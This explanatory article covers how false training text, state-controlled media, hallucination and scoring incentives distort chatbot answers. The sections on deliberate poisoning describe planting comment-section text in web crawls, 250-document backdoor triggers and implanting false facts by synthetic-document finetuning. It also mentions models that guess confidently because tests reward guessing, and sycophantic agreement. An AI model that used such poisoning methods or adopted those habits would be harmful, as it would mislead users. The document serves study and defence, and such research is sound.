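# How false inputs, controlled sources and impersonation distort what chatbots tell users

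## How a chatbot produces an answer, and where false information can enter

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. The best known, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Its predictions depend on the text its developer trained it on, on instructions the developer adds later and, in many current products, on web pages the chatbot fetches while it answers. If some of that material is false, or if someone has kept true information out of it, the answer can also be false, and it will usually read as smoothly as a correct one.

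Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. A story that a propagandist invents and plants is disinformation, but someone who believes the story and repeats it is spreading only misinformation. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces without anyone having supplied it. Impersonation means presenting a text, voice, image, website or chatbot as coming from a person or institution that did not produce it, as when someone copies a newspaper's website and fills it with made-up articles. An information controller is anyone who decides what text a chatbot learns from, can look up or is instructed to prefer. Governments, publishers, platforms and developers can all play this role, and they can distort answers without writing anything false if they withhold true information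 from the chatbot.

### How many people use chatbots for news and information

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in the summer of 2024. Pew changed the wording of the question in between, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. Searching for information was the most common use, at 42% of all adults, while 20% used chatbots for medical advice and 13% for news.

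A small but growing share of Americans get news from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) found in an August 2026 survey that 15% of adults got news from them at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did and only 1% preferred them to other news sources. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that 57% of those who ever got news this way reported running into inaccurate information at least sometimes, which leaves out any errors they didn't notice. Fewer adults, 8%, had turned to chatbots for information about the 2026 midterms, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026).

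The widest international figures come from a yearly online survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. The University of Oxford says the survey reached almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% between 2025 and 2026, with 17% of the youngest age group using them and 5% of the oldest. The growth came mostly from Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. The trade publication Press Gazette pointed out that weekly use was not rising in the United States, whereas Pew found a jump from 9% to 15% there. But the two surveys asked different questions. Someone who consults a chatbot about the news once a month may well answer "sometimes" to Pew and not count as a weekly user.

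Both sets of figures probably understate how many people read machine-written answers, because search engines now place AI summaries above their results, where many people see them without having decided to ask a chatbot anything. According to Eddy (2026), *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, 77% of American adults see these summaries at least sometimes.

The Reuters Institute found that a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable, even though the chatbot may have learned from that same source. This use ranks especially high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor.

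### Pretraining: what the model learns from text

Suppose a junior health minister resigned last week and several newspapers reported it. A user now gives a chatbot the minister's name and asks, "Did this minister resign?"

The first stage in producing an answer is pretraining, which takes place months before the user asks a question. The developer gathers a huge corpus, much of it from the web, and has the model predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. After each prediction, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the actual next piece more probable. When training ends, the model keeps only these parameters and does not look things up in the corpus.

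The model stores statistical patterns, not a list of checked facts with dates and sources. After the words "the health minister," for example, some names are likely and most are not. A claim repeated on thousands of pages leaves a strong pattern whether it is true, false or out of date. The developer chooses which pages to collect and which to filter out, but writers, publishers who allow or refuse copying, and, in some countries, censors have already influenced what is available.

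Every page in the corpus dates from before the minister's resignation, so the most probable answer is that the minister is still in office. Chatbots have made this mistake about much more famous people. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that in a 2025 test by European public broadcasters, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis, who had already died. The German broadcaster DW described assistants that still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office.

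Stale or false text is only part of the problem, because pretraining produces errors even when every sentence in the corpus is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement, and judging whether a given statement is true. They turn the model into a judge by a simple rule. If the model gives a statement a probability above a certain threshold, the judge marks it valid; otherwise the judge marks it an error. They then imagine testing this judge on a half-and-half mixture of true statements and randomly chosen plausible errors. The rate at which the model itself generates errors has a lower limit:

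error rate ≥ 2 × (the judge's rate of mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. The paper argues that δ is small after pretraining. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a birthday never appeared in the corpus, the judge has no pattern to use and will be wrong close to half the time. The formula doubles that error rate to nearly one, so a model that names a date will nearly always name a wrong one.

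The same research gives a rule of thumb for how often this should happen. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus can be used to estimate how many never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The prime minister's resignation is safe from this sort of error because thousands of pages report it. A junior minister's resignation, reported in only two short articles, is much more vulnerable.

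Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proof has limits. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, so the proof doesn't explain why finished chatbots, which have had plenty of further training, don't admit ignorance more often.

### Post-training and the system prompt

Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into something that answers questions. The developer supplies example answers and ratings of the model's own attempts, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This often helps. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which post-training reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But the developer also chooses what to reward, and they attribute chatbots' confident guessing to that choice.

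Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt, and developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a May 2025 trial in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The scoring argument shows that an incentive to guess exists but doesn't measure its strength, so it is harder to establish how much guessing comes from scoring rather than from other parts of training. In the minister example, the argument predicts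 that a chatbot will answer with a plain "No" when "I have no information after last spring" would have been better.

The model next receives the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's question. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company puts one at the start of every conversation in its own apps to supply recent information and encourage behaviour such as factual, objective discussion. Updates to these prompts don't apply to products that other businesses build on the same model, so two chatbots that use the same model can answer differently.

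The software developer Simon Willison, who compares successive versions of these prompts on his blog, found a line in the prompt for Claude 4.6 stating that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Without it, he explains, the model would deny this. Its training text ended too early to settle the matter, and the many accurate reports in it that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election led to a false answer about the 2024 election. Anthropic dropped the line in Claude 4.7, whose training text reached into January 2026.

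A patch like this works for a president, but no developer is going to write one for a junior health minister. Anyone who can add a correcting line can also add a slanted one, as shown by the history of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Live search, the written answer and its citations

Live search is the usual remedy for old training text. The model produces a search query, perhaps the minister's name and the word "resigns". A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and software copies passages from some of them into the model's input, alongside the system prompt and the question. The model then generates its answer from an input that includes last week's newspaper reports. The search doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the next user asks the same question and no search runs, the old answer can come back.

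Several parties influence what enters at this stage. The search company ranks the pages, publishers decide whether the chatbot may read theirs, and anyone with a website can put up a new one. The search may return a page about a different minister with the same surname, an old article, or a fake one. The developer's rules for searching and citing also affect what enters, and users can rarely read them. When Willison questioned Claude Fable 5.1 about its instructions, the model described separate blocks on web search and citation that Anthropic does not publish. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic confirms that the version of the instructions it publishes is one used in some chats with web search turned off.

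The user's question can also introduce false information. "Why did the minister resign?" assumes that the minister resigned, and a chatbot may accept that assumption even if it is wrong. A toolkit from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, lists oversensitivity to a question's wording among the ways assistants get news wrong. This includes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

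The model writes the final answer one piece at a time, like everything else it writes. Fetched passages and patterns from training both shape the result, and readers can't tell from the finished sentence which of them a given detail came from. A citation helps by naming a page, but readers have to open the page to learn whether it supports the sentence. In the broadcasters' 2025 test, a third of the answers had serious sourcing problems, according to the EBU.

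Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. The contrast is less stark than it looks, because only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news. Roughly four or five in ten of those users therefore click through regularly, if they described their habits accurately. The rest mostly take the answer as it stands, and a friendly tone makes that easier. In an experiment with 477 people, more conversational answers earned more trust even when they were false, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

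Answers from memory and answers from fetched pages therefore go wrong in different ways. A model answering from memory is unreliable on recent or obscure events, can merge two people into one, and gives the user no document to check. Correcting these errors requires further training or a line in the system prompt. An answer from a fetched page can reflect new information within hours, but it is only as accurate as the page. A search on a thinly covered subject may find only one bad page, though the user can at least check it. The two problems can also combine when a search finds nothing useful and the model fills the gap from memory.

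### False source, misreported source, no source

If the minister never resigned but the chatbot answers "Yes, on Tuesday," the error could have happened in three quite different ways.

A chatbot can give a false answer because its source is false. For example, a website posing as a newspaper may publish a report of a resignation that never happened, which the chatbot then summarises accurately. The model has worked as designed, so the fault lies with whoever wrote the page and with whatever let it reach the chatbot. Disinformation and impersonation mostly reach users this way.

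The source may have been true and the chatbot misreported it. Perhaps the opposition had demanded that the minister resign, or the article was about a predecessor. A true source can also mislead because it is out of date. In an example that Gizmodo took from the broadcasters' test, Copilot was asked whether to worry about bird flu and answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006, which was accurate when it was published. The outdated answer about the pope is the same kind of error if it came from training text that was accurate when it was written.

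A chatbot can also give a false answer that came from no source. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. Each gave a different title and year, all wrong, though the titles were credible for a computer scientist. No page had misled them about a dissertation called "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", because no such dissertation exists. This is hallucination in the strict sense, and removing false pages from the web would not prevent it.

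The three look identical to the user. Published figures often fail to separate them too. The EBU counts "hallucinated and/or outdated information" together, although outdated statements, unlike hallucinated ones, usually have a real source. To tell them apart, someone has to trace the claim to a page and then check whether the page is accurate. This is often possible with live search. When the answer comes from training, the user has no page to start from, and a false statement the model learned from its training data can be very hard to distinguish from one it made up.

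## How false statements in training text become false answers

A model can learn false statements from its training text. Kalai and colleagues proved that it would produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in that text were true. Their proof gives a lower limit on the error rate, and the many errors in real training text can push the rate above that limit.

### Facts that appear only once

How high the minimum is depends on the kind of fact. Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can work out one person's birthday from another's. For facts of this sort, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

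error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of statements of this kind in the corpus, and s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the corpus. |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ is again the calibration error.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, so s is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half. If δ is close to zero, the model will give a wrong birthday at least about 18% of the time. The total deduction shrinks as the corpus grows, so "at least 20%" works as a rule of thumb.

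The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements so far concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of any further statements will concern people who haven't appeared at all. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, and its errors fall mainly on people missing from the corpus, whose birthdays it can only guess. The same theorem shows that a well-calibrated model can bring its error rate down to about s, so the bound is close to the lowest rate such a model could achieve.

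Pretraining does not reward a model for declining to answer. Training adjusts the model to lower a score called the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. If the model's probabilities for likely-looking statements were consistently too high or too low, rescaling them would lower the loss, so training tends to correct them. Most sentences that begin "She was born on" end with a date, so a well-calibrated model will end them with a date too, whether or not the corpus contained the right one.

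A model that never erred on such facts would have to be badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a table of stored answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so hallucination is avoidable in principle. In OpenAI's summary of the research, they add that models will always need some way to abstain, because some questions are unanswerable however good the model is.

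Missing facts don't explain every error. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than single letters, which V3 handled badly.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that one-off details produce unavoidable errors after pretraining, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not. This helps explain why a chatbot can give an invented birthday in a well-formed sentence.

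### Scoring that rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent tests to see how many rewarded guessing over admitting doubt. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

The researchers propose putting a confidence target in the question itself. If the target is t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 60% sure would lose three points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 9), so it does better to abstain. A model that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average. The researchers want the best-known tests to adopt this rule, because developers would still care more about those leaderboards than about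 a specialised hallucination test.

Confidence targets work only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. OpenAI figures that the researchers reprint show that GPT-4's confidence tracked its accuracy on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training. Confidence targets also can't do much about a falsehood that appeared so often in the training text that the model assigns it a high probability, because the model would meet the target and give the wrong answer.

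### How much false text it takes to change an answer

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how repetition affects facts a model already has. They continued pretraining open-weight Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on new text, as developers do to update a model. The new text covered 52 simple facts in styles such as news reports, encyclopedia entries and forum posts. Some passages gave the true answer, for instance that the cheetah is the fastest animal, and others gave a plausible false one, the tiger. They set the share of false passages at 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%.

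Their measure of the model's preference is the difference between two log-likelihoods:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

ΔLL is positive when the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and negative when it favours the false one. If "cheetah" has a probability of 0.6 and "tiger" 0.1, ΔLL is about +1.8. If training changes these to 0.2 and 0.5, ΔLL falls to about −0.9. This measure picks up changes that a right-or-wrong score would miss, since the probability of "tiger" can rise a lot while the model still answers "cheetah".

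The researchers also sorted the models' written answers into correct, false and ambiguous. With a 10% false share, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% or more the rate exceeded 55% for every model size, with a peak of about 64% in the largest. The share of ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35%. So the false text replaced correct answers without making the models noticeably less sure, which weakens the case for any remedy that relies on the model abstaining when in doubt.

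The new text contained only passages about the tested facts, so 10% means that one in ten passages on the subject was false, not that a tenth of all the model's training text was. For a well-reported event, a propagandist would need an enormous number of pages to reach half. On an obscure subject, a few pages might be enough, and a government that scripts most of the news in its language can reach that share without planting anything.

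A model's preference for the true answer tended to hold steady over many updates and then flip to the false one within a few. When all the text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, each using four short passages. Preferences shifted more on concrete, common facts than on specialised ones. After training in English, the models also gave correct answers less often when asked the same questions in Russian, though more of those replies were ambiguous than false.

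Early in training, the models could also produce fluent justifications for the false claims they had learned, such as that helium has four protons. With more training, the false answers remained but the justifications broke down into repeated text and fragments. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning also fell sharply, which seems at odds with the paper's claim that overall performance held up. Some of the larger doses of false text probably damaged the models more generally. But scores on TruthfulQA, a standard test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, barely changed, so a developer who relied on it could have missed the altered facts.

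### From a learned falsehood to a briefing or a decision

People often ask chatbots for summaries and advice, which may draw on a false fact along with many others. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a model's answer to a direct question about a fact predicts how it handles that fact in these less direct uses. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact, and trained matching models on the true versions.

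They then used the models in a guessing game with eight cards, each naming a city. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is among four of the cards. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers, and it still picks the right card if one answer is wrong. Because the rule never changes, the pick can change only if the model's answers change.

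Direct questions alone would have badly overstated the effect on decisions in the game. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time, but in the game, picks of the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the truthfully trained models. Qwen3.5-9B favoured the false capital in 99.6% of direct comparisons and led to it in 2.7% of games.

False statements can also affect a model's answers about facts it still seems to get right. In a version with half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 facts, which seemed unaffected, accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct pick changed to the false capital. Two models trained on true statements differed in this way on only about three games. Some wrong answers also looked unrelated to the planted claim. Gemma-2-9B's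 accuracy in the game dropped from 88.1% to 61.7%, much more than its extra picks of the false capital could explain. This is because a mixture of answers that fit Paris and answers that fit Berlin can point to a third city.

Part of this gap may exist because the training text repeated bare sentences. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that training on more varied documents made little difference to a model's answers to direct questions but strongly affected whether it used a false fact in related tasks. Real propaganda tells one story in many forms, so it is closer to their varied documents than to a thousand copies of a sentence about Berlin.

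Tian and Rizoiu tested something closer to that situation, using real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said 183 people had faced legal action over the fires, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting one. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on neutral text mixed with 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the total. They trained other copies of the model on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text alone.

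In each of three training runs, every copy then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after the corrected posts. Thirteen of those 15 answers responded to requests that didn't mention arson. The claim was most common in briefings, appearing in seven of nine. The samples are small, and results for the false posts varied widely between runs (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12), though neither control produced more than one such answer in a run.

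Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183. Others mentioned 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a fact-checker who searched for the false number would have missed more than half. To find out which part of the posts caused the false claims, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the wrong figure but accurate legal wording produced no claims of arrests, while passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but spoke of "arrests for arson" produced them in 58.3% of answers.

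### Documents that admit they are false

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a warning on a false document keeps a model from learning its contents, as part of a study of how to implant facts on purpose. Their method, synthetic document finetuning, continues the training of a finished chat model on AI-written papers, news articles and textbook passages that all treat one false claim as true. They usually used 40,000 such documents and as many ordinary web pages. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F.

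In some runs, the researchers opened every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also specified which parts were untrue. The notices weakened the effect for outlandish claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but made little or no difference for plausible ones. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it identified them as false. Training evidently strengthened the association between cakes and 450 °F regardless of the notice.

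One treatment did block the effect. The researchers put the false claims into conversations that instructed the model to pretend they were true. When the researchers later removed those instructions, the model gave correct answers again. They hypothesize that training had taught the model to associate the claims with role-play, without changing its ordinary answers.

Labeling a page "satire" may therefore offer less protection than its publisher assumes. A proper debunking is different because it argues against the claim throughout, and the corrected bushfire posts did far less harm than the originals.

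Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing the names altogether, also had no strong effect on what the model learned. An invented medical paper may therefore do no more harm than an anonymous page with the same content, at least through training. The model learned a claim better from consistent documents that stated it directly.

The models mostly kept to the plausible falsehoods even when told to reason from first principles, or when a second model pointed out contradictions over four rounds of argument. Extra reasoning rarely helped either, with models changing sides partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that models they trained on documents about a single false fact also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while their scores on three general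 benchmarks hardly changed.

### Deliberate poisoning

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to change what a model says or does. The experiments above show that false text can have this effect when researchers control the training. An outside attacker also has to get the text into the training data and hope that it survives the developer's later steps.

Very little false text might be needed to make a model give harmful medical answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training corpus, by replacing 0.001% of its text with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to produce harmful medical statements, but they matched clean models on the benchmarks that developers commonly use for medical AI. Clinicians had to assess the harm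 by reading the output, and they did so without knowing which model had written it.

The same researchers proposed checking a chatbot's answers rather than its training data. Software extracts the medical claims from an answer and flags any it can't find in a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9% of harmful content. The approach suits medicine because experts have already compiled such databases. It would be much harder to build one for recent political events, and even in medicine a true but very recent finding could be flagged as an error.

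In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models of every size, while 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models much harder to attack.

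But the 250 documents implanted only a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally, but they weren't taught anything false. The number therefore doesn't apply to propaganda. A trigger phrase is so rare that the planted documents can almost entirely determine what a model writes after it, whereas a false claim about a war or a vaccine is contradicted by all the accurate pages on the subject. The false claim also has to appear in answers to ordinary questions that don't contain a trigger. Slocum and colleagues typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to shift a model towards one false claim, using training concentrated on that claim.

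In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined whether planted text would reach a training corpus. They looked at public comment sections, where outsiders can add text to pages they don't own. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the comments on copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of the simulated comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed an open developer's filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data.

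Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the archive is more than Wikipedia's share of a comparable corpus, which is 0.067% of documents. That comparison assumes that someone plants text on every page with a comment section, and it ignores any spam protection that doesn't show up in an archived copy. Text planted in comments could still reach the training data in principle. Text in automated advertisements, which they also tried, never did, because the crawler doesn't capture it.

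Researchers pretrained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% without it. After post-training on ordinary instructions and conversations, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points.

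### Whether the results hold for the largest models

None of these experiments pretrained a model with more than 13 billion parameters from scratch, and the models behind the leading chatbots are much larger. The results suggest that the effect of model size depends on when the false text is added. Graf and colleagues added it during pretraining, and post-training then erased a larger share of the resulting shift in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Slocum and colleagues added their documents after post-training, in much heavier doses. Across open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models took up the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones, and the method also worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family.

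These findings are compatible because larger models seem to learn more from a given amount of text, whether that text is a falsehood or part of the developer's later training. Scattered propaganda in a pretraining corpus may therefore have little effect on a finished chatbot, while false text in a later update could have a much larger one. This is an extrapolation, since companies rarely disclose how they train their models. Graf and colleagues also measured only preferences between companies, not false statements of fact, so post-training might be less effective at removing a false claim that its examples don't address.

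### What filtering and correction achieve

Filters discard most of the web before pretraining, but they mostly don't check whether the text is true. The filters that Graf and colleagues ran remove pages that are too short, too repetitive, poorly written or in the wrong language. Pages with planted comments passed only slightly less often than pages with the original comments (5.5% against 7.2%). Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed the signal from cruder planted text, such as backdoor strings meant to trigger gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims kept their meaning.

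Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and look for text that appears between one crawl and the next. Website owners can also require people to log in before posting. These measures target text that outsiders add to someone else's page, so they would do nothing about a false article that a site publishes under its own name.

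Once a model has learned a falsehood, leaving it out of later training isn't enough to remove it. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their capital-city models further on text that left out the affected countries, the false capitals became more common, rising from 121 to 146 of 165 answers. In the bushfire experiment, the false figure of 183 became less common, falling from 22 of 48 replies to 3, but the models still gave numbers that were too high. When the researchers checked the replies against two fixed limits, both above the true figure of 24, wrong results rose from 78 to 86 of 96. Models trained on neutral text also did badly, with 68 wrong results, so the posts were responsible for only part of the error.

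Training on true statements works better, though it can look more successful than it is. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true capitals in the training text with false ones, then retrained the models on the true ones. On direct questions, the retrained models preferred the correct capital at least 96.4% of the time. In the guessing game, they scored 10.8%, slightly worse than chance, while models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same retraining. This result comes from three runs of one model, and in two other model families the retraining hurt even the models that had never seen the false statements. When the researchers instead put the false statements alongside the true ones, which is closer to what a web corpus contains, the models still scored 82.7% in the game after retraining, down from 88.8% before it.

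## How government control of the press reaches training data

A government that controls a country's newspapers also shapes much of the online text in that country's language. Developers take most of their training text from the web, so slanted text can reach a language model without anyone planting it. Waight, Yang and colleagues traced this route through six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

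### From a government script to a training corpus

In China, government control of the press often reaches training data through scripted articles. The government writes them, and the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body has newspapers print them. Party and commercial papers both carry the articles, and other websites copy all or part of them. Crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, save the copies, and developers build corpora from the saved pages. A model trained on such a corpus learns the government's wording and can repeat its claims in a neutral tone with no sign of where they came from, whereas readers of a party newspaper can see whose paper it is.

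State control of the press can affect what chatbots say even if the government never intended it to. The same researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, though they expect future attempts. State news is also easier for crawlers to collect because it is often free to read, while many independent publishers charge for access.

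A government that controls the press can remove text as well as add it. Suppose the web holds 100 pages about a policy, 60 favourable and 40 critical. The government can raise the favourable share to 80% by publishing another 100 favourable pages (160 of 200) or by deleting 25 of the critical ones (60 of 75). Deletion requires changing far fewer pages, but it only works on sites the government has power over, whereas anyone can publish more pages.

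Researchers can find text a government has added to a corpus by searching for copies of it. Any count of state-written pages understates how far the government has shaped the corpus, though, because it misses criticism that was deleted or never written.

### Chinese state media in an open corpus

For their first study, Waight and colleagues needed text they knew the state had written or selected. They used 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had attributed to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries officially approved content. They call both sources "state-coordinated media", and searched for the same wording in nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents from CulturaX, an open training corpus derived from Common Crawl, the public web archive.

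The comparison used sequences of five words:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b record how often each five-word sequence occurs in the two documents. The researchers counted a match when the result was at least 0.2. Two documents that each have 100 different sequences, all used once, would need to share at least 20 of them to match. Two research assistants checked a sample by hand. Even among pairs just above the cut-off, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other judged that 95% did.

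About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The researchers' most quoted comparison is that state-coordinated text was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure includes state wording copied onto any site, but only Wikipedia pages hosted by Wikipedia itself. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text the same way they had searched for state text, they found a fairer but still large ratio of about 12.

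Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the state articles, often because official phrases had become the standard way to write about a subject. The 1.64% therefore measures the spread of official wording more than the spread of complete articles.

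### Phrases that commercial models had memorised

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models' output. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and 1,000 typical of the other documents. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if fewer than about four in ten characters had to be changed to make the two match.

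Two Claude models and three GPT models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. One phrase reproduced exactly was a string of party slogans ending in the "Two Upholds". These percentages don't measure how much state media was in the models' training data, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training text and the researchers chose phrases that were especially likely to be memorized.

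A model might also complete a slogan correctly because the wording allows only one ending. To test this, Waight and colleagues calculated the entropy of each opening, a measure of how unpredictable its ending is:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every ending found in a sample of CulturaX, and p is how often that ending occurs. An opening that always ends the same way has an entropy of zero. Entropy was zero for 44% of the ordinary phrases but only about 6% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. The researchers also tried three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripted articles, and models reproduced a few of these too. Claude Opus, for instance, closely reproduced part of a Xi speech on developing talent, which is hard to explain unless the model had trained on some version of the text.

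### Training a model on scripted news

Memorising a government's phrases may not change a model's opinions, so the third study tested whether it does by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text. The researchers trained one copy on scripted articles and another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained a third copy on ordinary Chinese web documents after removing state-coordinated text. They then gave all the copies the same post-training, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions.

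The researchers asked each copy 144 Chinese-language questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After only 6,400 training examples from scripted articles, GPT-4o picked the copy's answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

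The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples show how far the copies could diverge:

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" (translated) |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power "concentrated in the central government" |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy" |
| Unscripted news from state-controlled papers | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a "hybrid" political system |
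| Ordinary web documents | Yes, an "autocratic state" led by the Communist Party |

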